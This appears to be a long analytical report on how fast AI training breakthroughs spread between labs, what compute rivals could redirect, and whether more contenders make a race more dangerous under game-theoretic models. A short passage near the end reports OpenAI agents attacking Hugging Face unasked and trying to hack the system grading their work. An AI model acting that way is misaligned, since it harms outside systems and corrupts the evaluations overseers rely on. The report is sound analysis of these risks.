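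Some of these steps can overlap. Epoch AI thinks that developers can add chips in the middle of a run, with some engineering effort, so they needn't wait for the whole block. Suppose a lab has 200,000 H100e ready and can free another 100,000 each week until it has 600,000. It would finish a 10²⁷ FLOP run in 11 weeks if it waited for all of them, but in under nine if it started at once and added the others as they became free.

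The time from discovery to trained model is the delay plus the length of the run. For a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, Google would need about 8 to 11 weeks with a quarter of its running chips, if its sites worked well together. OpenAI would need 10 to 13 weeks with 600,000 H100e, the low estimate of what it could redirect. The same run would take 20 to 23 weeks on the first phase of Stargate UAE alone.

For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, preparation matters more than the number of chips. With 600,000 H100e, OpenAI could finish the run in five days if it could use that many chips efficiently on a smaller model, but it would first need three to six weeks to prepare. A national laboratory with enough chips but no experience of frontier training might take six months to start, and by then the result would be much less useful.

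The public would probably hear about the model even later. Epoch AI compared the research spending of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, with the models they trained, and matched each period's spending to models released one quarter later. A company in a sprint could skip the release and use the model internally as soon as it was good enough.

### How many models will pass each line by 2028

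In April 2025, Epoch AI's data included about 30 publicly available models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and two trained with more than 10²⁶. Kumar and Manning forecast how these totals would grow by the end of 2028.

| Training compute | Median forecast | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | 165 models | 103–306 |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP | 81 models | 45–148 |

The forecast assumes that the compute used for AI grows about 4.1 times a year, and that training released models takes 40 per cent of it in 2025 and 2026 and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. It divides that share between models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023, when each tenfold size band received roughly ten times as much total compute as the band below it. This implies a similar number of models in each band, which is why the median forecast for models within a factor of ten of the largest run stays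 at 14 to 16 a year even as the runs grow.

Much of the uncertainty comes from what share of all the compute used to train a year's models goes to the largest run. If the share is half, at most two developers can do a run of that size, while up to 20 can if it is 5 per cent. The share has ranged from 15 per cent in 2022 to 46 per cent in 2020, when the largest model was GPT-3. Kumar and Manning expect more developers to join the leaders.

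Epoch AI projects about 30 models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. The projection covers only notable models whose training compute Epoch can estimate. Far below the frontier, where many models attract little attention, the true number could be four times Epoch's count.

McCandlish's disclosure suggests these forecasts may be too high at 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP each, and he has since halved his estimate of the hardware behind them. If other outside estimates have similar errors, fewer models have passed 10²⁶ FLOP than the databases show. Better methods could also make future runs smaller, since a developer that can train the same model with a tenth of the compute may use the rest for experiments or for serving customers.

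Both forecasts count models, not holders. A single lab may release several models above the threshold in a year, so 81 models could come from 16 developers if each released about five. A company that rents out 100,000 chips but trains no models adds nothing to the total, even though a customer with a new method could use those chips to pass 10²⁶ FLOP in a month.

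## How quickly a new method reaches other holders

A holder can't test a new method, adapt its code or free up chips for a run until it knows what the method is. The discoverer's rivals have to wait for a publication or a leak, or work the method out for themselves. In the best-documented cases, they took between ten weeks and two years to learn enough about the method and build a comparable model.

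### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer a simple model of what better efficiency does for different holders. In slightly simplified notation, a model's performance *p* is

*p* = *a*(*h*(*i*))

where *i* is spending on training compute, *h* converts money into operations, and *a* converts operations into performance. Both *h* and *a* improve over the years. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and only $5 in 2021. During a sprint the hardware barely changes, so a breakthrough in method works almost entirely through *a*.

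Better efficiency lowers the cost of a given level of performance, so more holders can reach it (the access effect). It also increases the performance that a given budget buys, so the largest holders can surpass anything that existed before (the performance effect).

In 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation, a holder with 325,000 H100e can complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, and a holder with 3,250 can complete one of 10²⁵ FLOP. If a discovery made every operation worth ten of the old ones, the smaller holder could train a model that used to take 10²⁶ FLOP and 32,500 H100e. The rent for the chips to train such a model would fall to a tenth of what it was. The larger holder could train a model that used to take 10²⁸ FLOP, for which it would have needed almost every chip Google was running at the end of 2025.

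The table shows what each holder's 90-day run is worth, in FLOP of the old method.

| Holder | Before the discovery | Both know the method | Only the large holder knows it | After three shared tenfold gains, with a ceiling at 10²⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 325,000 H100e | 10²⁷ | 10²⁸ | 10²⁸ | 10²⁸ |
| 3,250 H100e | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁸ |
| Large holder's advantage | 100 times | 100 times | 1,000 times | None |

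When both holders get the method at the same time, the large one keeps its hundredfold advantage. That could matter a lot if some valuable ability appears only above a threshold. If the threshold were 5 × 10²⁷, the large holder would cross it immediately, while the small one would need a further fiftyfold improvement.

The advantage of having more computing capacity shrinks when performance has a ceiling, beyond which a better model is no more useful. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger computing budget adds almost nothing. Even at a ceiling, the owner of many chips stays ahead if the breakthrough's benefits come from running models at large scale.

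Secrecy increases the advantage of large developers. In Pilz and colleagues' basic model, every holder learns of an improvement at the same time, which they consider unrealistic. Large developers can hire many of the best researchers, so they often find improvements first, and they have become less willing to publish them. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues argue that by then, improvements were reaching other companies mainly when employees changed jobs.

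### GPT-3

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, along with a paper describing how it worked. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which Ben Cottier completed in late 2022, examines how other developers obtained similar models.

DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. OpenAI had probably delayed that paper by about four months, so its real lead was closer to a year. DeepMind and Google already had enough chips, data and engineers. Cottier thinks they were held back because they didn't know how useful such models would be or how predictably they would improve with size, which a single convincing result could show.

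Meta made the first successful deliberate copy of GPT-3, OPT-175B, which appeared 23 months after the original. Cottier estimates that OpenAI spent about $49 million on compute for GPT-3, including experiments and failed attempts, and that Meta spent about $6 million. Meta had the advantage of newer chips and of software that other developers had released for training large models.

Across all the cases he studied, Cottier ranks access to compute as the main obstacle and expertise as the second. The two could partly replace each other. With a compute budget of about $2 million, a developer would have needed the talent and hardware of the top three to seven labs. With $10 million, it would have had room for more mistakes, and about four people with two years of relevant experience between them would have been enough.

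This ranking fits small groups well but Meta less well. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, set out to copy GPT-3 using chips that CoreWeave provided for free, but its model had 20 billion parameters instead of 175 billion. Meta's project took about 78 days, including 33 for training, with a core team of 11 people. Most of the 23 months had passed before the project began, so the delay probably had more to do with Meta's priorities than with its resources.

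Compute would hardly be an obstacle to copying GPT-3 now. Training it took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which 100 H100s could perform in 90 days.

### Reasoning models

The next major method spread faster. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI said it had trained the model with reinforcement learning, and that results improved with more training and more time spent on each problem. It didn't publish the details of the training method, and hid the model's full reasoning from users.

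DeepSeek showed a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks later, and Google released one in December. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek published the finished model, R1, with its weights (the model's parameters) and a paper explaining how it was trained. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that R1 was 130 days behind the first closed model with the same score, which is exactly how long o1-preview had been out. xAI and Anthropic released reasoning models in February.

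Learning this one method removed much of DeepSeek's lag. Its previous model, V3, came out in December 2024 and could not reason in this way. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?*, an online tracker, V3 was 9.8 months behind the closed model it matched, the widest gap on record. R1 came out less than four weeks later and was a little over four months behind. The two figures come from different indexes by the testing company Artificial Analysis, but the fall is too large for the difference in indexes to explain all of it.

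What these companies mainly lacked was knowledge, rather than compute or staff. DeepSeek had trained V3, on which it built R1, with a cluster of only 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. All of the companies already had teams that trained large models. OpenAI's announcement gave them the most valuable piece of knowledge, which was that the approach worked. After DeepSeek's paper, outsiders needed much less skill to follow, and university researchers reproduced parts of the result on small models within weeks.

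A lab that made a similar discovery during a sprint might therefore lose much of its lead by announcing it, even without giving details. If OpenAI's researchers learned enough from a rival's announcement to begin, OpenAI would need about 10 to 13 weeks to prepare and complete a 10²⁷ FLOP run on the chips it could redirect.

### A newcomer with money and chips

xAI had to build everything at once. Elon Musk founded the company in March 2023 and recruited researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind and other established labs. It released its first model, Grok-1, that November. Grok 2 followed in August 2024, trained on chips that xAI rented from Oracle. Grok 3 came out in February 2025 and briefly led a public ranking based on users' votes. It took xAI 23 months to get from its founding to the frontier.

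A lack of chips limited xAI for much of that time. It released Grok 3 five months after the first 100,000 chips of Colossus started running. xAI raised about $12 billion in 2024, but it still had to build a working data centre. A lack of knowledge was less of a problem because the people it hired had learned the methods at other labs, as one would expect from Pilz and colleagues' account of secrecy.

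xAI's example is encouraging for a rich newcomer that can attract experienced researchers, but less so for a state that has money and chips but no such researchers. It is also weak evidence that a newcomer could join a sprint quickly, because even if xAI had had its chips on the day it was founded, it would have needed months to recruit a team and build its software. A newcomer that began after a breakthrough would probably miss the first sprint.

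### Open-weight models in 2026

The gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones gives a rough idea of how fast capabilities spread now. For each open-weight model, Raschka looks back to the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

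The lag depends on the date of measurement as well as the model. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and it has fallen another day behind every day since. Averaging over time avoids this problem. Using its own index, Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026.

Public tests may also overstate how well open models perform. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds that open models lag by about four to six months on the public tests, but by eight to ten months on those with secret questions. Developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen. A three-month lag is probably near the low end of the true range for work that the tests don't cover.

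A matching score can also come from a different method. Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how little a developer may need to change. It uses the same base as the earlier Kimi K3 and differs mainly in having much more reinforcement learning (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). DW, the German broadcaster, reported that K3 matched or beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on some tests with far less computing power.

The closed labs have kept improving their models, as the performance effect implies. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on the index Raschka chose at the start of December, compared with Kimi's 337. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs could extend their lead by training directly on user feedback, which developers with fewer customers would struggle to copy. The newsletter has also described open models as in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep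 making more valuable tasks possible.

All of these measures count from the public release of a closed model rather than from the discovery. The lab may have had the model for weeks or months by then. If it kept the model for its own research, the public figures would understate the real lag.

### Distillation

Developers catch up partly through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. By November 2024, two months after OpenAI released o1-preview, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University had selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

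Distillation saves compute because a developer can generate a difficult answer once and reuse it many times. It isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors. In July 2026, American officials told Chinese regulators that some distillation could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side called distillation a standard technique and said it was open to acting against actual theft.

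A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models. But two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several, along with better engineering, algorithms and data.

The Chinese columnist 佘 (2026) argues in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that Kimi K3.1 Pro refutes the idea that Chinese progress is all copying, because Moonshot improved its model after American labs had tightened their defences. Moonshot attributes the gains in K3 to its own changes to the model's design and training. These are good reasons to doubt the American official's account, but the timing of K3.1 Pro is weaker evidence than 佘 suggests, because its base model predates the stronger defences and a developer can keep using answers it has already collected.

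American and Chinese developers borrow from each other. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers have built products on Chinese open models. Having a model's weights gives a developer much more than access to its answers, because the developer can adapt the model directly.

Distillation would be much less useful against a lab in a sprint. It requires the stronger model's answers, so a rival can't distill a model that the lab uses only internally. Even when the answers are available, training on them transfers some of the model's skills but doesn't reveal how the lab trained it. The Jiao Tong researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

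### Could AI research keep a leader ahead?

The historical lags come from a time when people did nearly all the research. A lab whose models speed up its own research might find a second improvement before anyone else has copied the first.

The best evidence comes from Anthropic, where METR staff worked for eleven weeks, ending in late October 2026, interviewing employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably improving at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were close to 1.3 or 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

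The central measurement uses Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, on which scores were growing 1.9 times as fast as before. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. The drop could mean that the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, in which case the acceleration is smaller than it looks, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to the tests than other companies do.

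In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert METR's findings into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Their group, the AI Futures Project, now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term roughly means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The group's simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. These forecasts do not independently confirm one another, because the whole update relies heavily on METR's report. Even the most aggressive version of the group's own model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up this large by November.

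A speed-up widens the gap between two labs if only the leader gets it. Suppose a leader is three months ahead of a rival, both have been improving at the same rate, and the leader alone then doubles its speed. Six months later, the leader has made 12 months' worth of progress at the old rate and the rival has made six, so the gap has grown from three months' worth of progress to nine. Raschka's method would show a lag of only four and a half months, because that is how long ago the leader passed the rival's current level. Public comparisons could therefore miss much of a leader's advantage while it is growing.

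If the rival also doubled its speed, it could cover the original three months of progress in six weeks. Such a speedup is quite possible, since Anthropic sells models that other companies can use in their work, and OpenAI has strong models of its own. A leader would extend its lead only if its best internal models were much more useful for research than anything its rivals could buy or build. It would also need enough chips to run both the AI researchers and their experiments, which favours the companies with the most chips.

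Anthropic evidently thinks its knowledge is worth protecting. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and described its aim as removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Outsiders therefore can't fully check the argument, and other labs can't easily learn from it.

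Cotra (2026) warns in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) stresses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no clear bottleneck to further acceleration, though he accepts that one could still appear or that the estimates could be wrong.

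Work other than coding may be one bottleneck. Thomas Kwa of METR notes that if such work strictly limits progress, faster coding can raise output only so far. For example, if researchers used to spend half their time on other work, even instant coding would at most double their output. In a similar case, a commenter on his post said AI let their team test more product ideas for less money, but the team found good ones about as often as before.

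METR's newer tests suggest that judgement might be the bottleneck. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present evidence in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities useful for AI research are growing fast. But models are still weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing which research direction to pursue is probably closer to these tasks than to coding.

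The results make it less likely that AI could completely take over a lab's research within a few months. They are weaker evidence against a lab's lead growing, because human researchers can supply the judgement while AI writes the code and runs the experiments. Even a 1.4-fold research speedup that rivals lacked would widen a three-month lead to more than five months' worth of progress after half a year.

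A leader may also decide not to use its advantage. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a digest of other outlets' reporting, reports that Anthropic has paired a delay to its next training run with a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement. OpenAI has also called for slower development but has given no details. A delay of weeks would do little to reduce a lead growing this fast, unless it also slowed the research.

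Theft could close the gap more quickly than any of the routes above. Lifland and colleagues think that China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model's weights, if an American lab trained one soon. China would still have to gather enough chips for a training run if it stole only the recipe, but with the weights it could skip that step and start running copies on its scattered sites.

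## Whether more contenders make a race more dangerous

When a new method leaks or spreads quickly, more developers can join the race to use it, and each has a reason to skip safety work that would slow it down. In most mathematical models of such races, extra contenders add danger, but the size of the effect varies widely, and under some conditions it disappears or reverses.

### Racing to the precipice

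*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

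Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score. If *µ* is 10, teams usually differ in capability by several points, so dropping precautions rarely changes who wins. If *µ* is 0.1, almost any team can win by taking the fewest precautions.

A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* is the team's enmity towards the others. At *e* = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model assumes a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level.

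Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. Cutting safety by a small amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *es*. The expected loss from the cut is *ε* times the team's existing chance of winning, which is 1/*n*. The gain and loss balance at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), so the risk of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*. Each extra team reduces the expected loss from cutting safety, because a team's own low safety matters only if it wins, and it wins less often against more rivals.

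If everyone knows everyone's capability, the risk depends on the gap Δ between the top two teams. To overtake the leader, the runner-up must set its safety level Δ below the leader's. This isn't worthwhile if the leader's safety is Δ/*e* or less, so the leader chooses Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity (*e* = 1) and a gap of 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the risk is 70 per cent. The average gap is *µ*/(*n* + 1), so it narrows as teams are added.

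If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams take more care than weak ones. The winner is then reckless only if every team is weak, which becomes less likely as more teams join the race.

The table applies the paper's formulas. Each cell gives the risk of disaster with two teams, then with five.

| *µ* | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
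|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50%, 80% | 67%, 83% | 67%, 83% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0%, 60% | 56%, 72% | 42%, 67% |
| 4 | 1 | 0%, 20% | 8%, 33% | 23%, 45% |
| 10 | 1 | 0%, 0% | 1.3%, 0.5% | 10%, 22% |

These percentages show when extra teams matter, but they aren't forecasts, because nobody has measured *µ* or *e* for a real race. Going from two teams to five adds the most risk when enmity is moderate and the teams know nothing. An extra team adds little risk when the race is already crowded. In the top row, when teams know nothing, a third team adds 17 percentage points and an eleventh adds less than one. Extra teams also add little when *µ* is close to zero, because the risk is near 100 per cent even with two teams. If teams know only their own capability, five are safer than two at full enmity once *µ* passes about 7.

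The race is never safer when teams have information than when they know nothing about themselves or their rivals. If each team already knows about itself, whether knowing about its rivals raises or lowers the risk depends on enmity. At *µ* = 1 and an enmity of one half, the risk with two teams is 42 per cent if they know about each other and 56 per cent if each knows only about itself.

### Luck and frustrated laggards

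The highest score always wins in that model, but research usually involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager add luck to a race between two states in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). Their model has a parameter *m*, called decisiveness, for how reliably a lead turns into victory. A state that leads by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)). A lead of 0.1 gives it a 52 per cent chance of winning if *m* is 1, 65 per cent if *m* is 6 and 99 per cent if *m* is 50.

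More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then greatly raises the chance of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. States that can see each other's progress may find they are far apart and feel less pressure, or find they are close and drop their precautions. In the paper's main example, with enmity of 0.9, openness is safer than secrecy when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6.

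Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the United States wrongly believed that it was far behind the Soviet Union in long-range missiles and rushed to build them. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The example fits the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose their cases to illustrate it, so the cases are weak evidence for it.

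Another of their results matters more for AI. The basic model assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, but in practice the loser may also run dangerous tests. If both states affect safety equally, neither knows its own capability, and enmity is 0.9, each chooses only 55 per cent of the safety it would otherwise have chosen. Each state's precautions protect both, so each leaves more of them to the other.

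Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* models a race in which two rivals can wait before deploying a technology. Both gain knowledge over time, partly by luck. In each period, each rival can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A rival that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy safely. Both would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster.

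In this model, a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. If enmity is high and the laggard's cruder version has a fair chance of success, the laggard gambles on it, so the risk falls if it catches up and can be more careful. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, it stays out until it catches up, so the risk rises when the gap closes. These results also hold with three or more racers. The paper's guess is that adding racers still increases the danger when secrets are hard to keep, because two leaders may both hold off in the hope of reaching a safe version first, and each has less hope of doing so when there are more racers.

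Safety research can backfire too. In one example with low enmity, the laggard holds off if full deployment has more than a 17 per cent chance of disaster, and the leader also holds off if the chance is above 20 per cent. Cutting the chance from 21 to 16 per cent would tempt both to deploy at full power, which would raise the total risk.

| Change | Armstrong and colleagues | Emery-Xu and colleagues | *Safety Not Guaranteed* |
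|---|---|---|---|
| More contenders | More risk, unless teams know only themselves and capability matters most | Two states only | Probably more risk |
| Smaller visible gap | More risk | More risk | More risk, unless enmity is high and the laggard is capable |
| Rivals can see each other | More risk at high enmity, sometimes less at low | More risk if small leads are decisive, otherwise less | Always visible |
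| More enmity | More risk | More risk | More risk or no change |

### From teams to chips

The size of the training run affects how tempting it is to skip safety work. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take Google 34 days with a quarter of its running chips and OpenAI 49 days with 600,000 H100e. OpenAI could almost close that 15-day gap by skipping two weeks of safety tests. Skipping the same tests at the first phase of Stargate UAE would still leave it far behind.

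A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take Google just over three days, OpenAI five, and Meta ten, using the low estimate of 300,000 H100e for Meta. Tesla could finish in 24 days if it used all its capacity. If Google spent two weeks on safety tests, OpenAI, Meta or anyone else with more than about 170,000 H100e could finish first by skipping such tests. Tesla would still finish about a week after Google. A breakthrough that works on small runs therefore adds contenders and makes recklessness more rewarding, which corresponds to a higher *n* and a lower *µ*.

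Luck, by contrast, reduces the danger. Even an experienced lab might take three to six weeks to prepare, a range wider than the 15-day gap between Google and OpenAI, so luck could decide which of them finishes first. By Emery-Xu and colleagues' reasoning, rivals have less reason to cut corners when a contest is this uncertain, and it is safer for them to know about one another.

Labs know more about their rivals' computing capacity than about their research. Epoch AI publishes estimates of the big fleets, so each lab has a fair idea of which others could move quickly. A lab that can see a rival's large fleet but not its research may assume the worst, as American planners did about Soviet missiles. A lab with a big fleet that has learned from a rival's announcement only that a method works, as several had after o1-preview, closely resembles the capable laggard that gambles.

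The models fit the real holders badly. A list of chip owners and tenants overstates the number of contenders, because only three to six companies could have redirected enough chips for a 90-day run of 10²⁷ FLOP at the end of 2025. The models also assume that each team's capability is independent of the others', but Anthropic's depends on chips from Google, a rival. Google would lose a large customer if Anthropic collapsed, so its enmity towards Anthropic is presumably lower than towards a competitor that pays it nothing. The models also include no outside party like the US government, which can change a contender's capability by granting or refusing chip licences.

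Enmity also varies between pairs of teams. An American lab may mind losing to China much more than losing to another American lab, but Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, *e*.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out another assumption, that a disaster hurts everyone equally. In *To regulate or not* (2019), only developers who ignore safety bear the risk, while careful ones spend more and move more slowly. The main findings of *Safety Not Guaranteed* hold even when an accident harms only the state that deployed the technology, because that state still wants the prize for winning.

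### Would a bigger catastrophe stop the race?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a large enough first-mover advantage leads players to deploy early, however large the shared catastrophe would be. Standard investment theory says that a firm should delay an irreversible step when a mistake would be costly, but in this model the advantage removes the value of waiting. A player who waits still suffers the disaster if its rival causes one, and loses the prize if its rival succeeds.

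*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people who favour racing have the payoffs wrong. They see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but the paper says they overrate the prize and leave out the chance that racing will provoke opponents who would otherwise have held back. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, go further and argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

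The disagreement is mostly about how much the winner gains and whether one side's restraint changes what the other does. Algebra can't settle either question. Two or three labs that can watch each other seem more likely to match each other's restraint than thirty labs that can't.

### The case against a single leader

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team with no rivals poses no risk, because it has no reason to skip any precautions and so chooses complete safety. This result depends on the assumption that a team can reach any level of safety if it takes enough precautions.

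Events in 2026 count against that assumption. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked, and tried to hack the system that graded their work. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, where he is chief executive. A lab without competitors might have had more time to prevent this, but it would still have needed to know how to do so.

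Relying on a single developer would also be risky. If every important system came from one training process, a hidden flaw in that process would be in all of them, and there would be no independently built model to compare them with. Amodei argues that competition can improve safety too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says the other companies took more interest in those practices after a few recruits had done so. He stands to benefit from this account and offers no figures, but the effect he describes depends on companies competing for staff.

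The models' calculated risk of disaster also excludes abuse of power, because it covers only failures of the technology. If the winner succeeds and uses its AI to dominate everyone else, the losers may be as badly off as after an accident, but the calculated risk doesn't change. With *µ* = 10, full enmity and no information, that risk is zero for two teams, even though the loser regards the result as no better than a disaster.

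The argument bears on the debate over a single national project. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI first. Merging American labs would end the race between them and let them share safety work. Armstrong and colleagues thought encouraging groups to merge was the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams.

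Others think a national project would make matters worse. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, argued in late 2024 against putting all Western development into one project, chiefly because it would concentrate so much power. In 2025 Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued that a national race to superintelligence would be self-defeating, because if the winner could dominate everyone else, its rivals would have a strong reason to attack before it finished.

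In the Armstrong formulas, the effect of merging labs depends heavily on the foreign reaction. With six teams that know one another's capabilities, *µ* = 1 and enmity of 0.5, the risk is 72 per cent. Merging them into two national projects cuts it to 42 per cent if enmity stays the same, but only to 67 per cent if enmity doubles. A government project that openly aimed to beat China could easily raise enmity that much, so the case for merging depends on diplomacy as well as on the number of labs.

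### The 2026 calls for a slowdown

Senior staff at several labs have described something like the pressure in these models. In July 2026 they signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. There is also some evidence of skimping on safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Competition may explain that, but managers sometimes ignore warnings even without rivals.

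On 12 September Amodei proposed a slowdown in three steps. Labs would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Amodei wrote that some coordination between companies was legally difficult and would need government support.

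The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly responded favourably the same day. Six days later, four paying AI subscribers sued all four companies in a federal court in California. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports their claim that the companies illegally agreed to coordinate a slowdown, which would reduce the value of their subscriptions. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself. They also don't object to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

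Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. Those statements show that the leaders liked the idea of a slowdown, but they are much weaker evidence of a working agreement, since none of the replies quoted in these reports sets a speed limit or a date. Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company welcomed a federal framework and didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin its safety work.

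Critics also doubt the companies' motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. A more charitable explanation, based on the model, is that a leader with a wide margin can take more safety precautions than anyone else. The leader would speak first under either explanation, so we can't tell from the timing which is right. Karpf also opposes an unregulated race. He calls the present contest between a handful of companies a recipe for the worst outcomes, and objects to letting them police themselves.

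US officials have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption for AI companies. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and antitrust exemptions together (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). By October the Trump administration was calling the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse but also proposes a structure for safety talks.

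The companies may not need an antitrust exemption for much of what they want to do. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Sharing test methods probably raises few antitrust problems. An agreement on how fast to improve products would do the most to slow a race, but it is much closer to what antitrust law exists to prevent.

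### Many holders, few landlords

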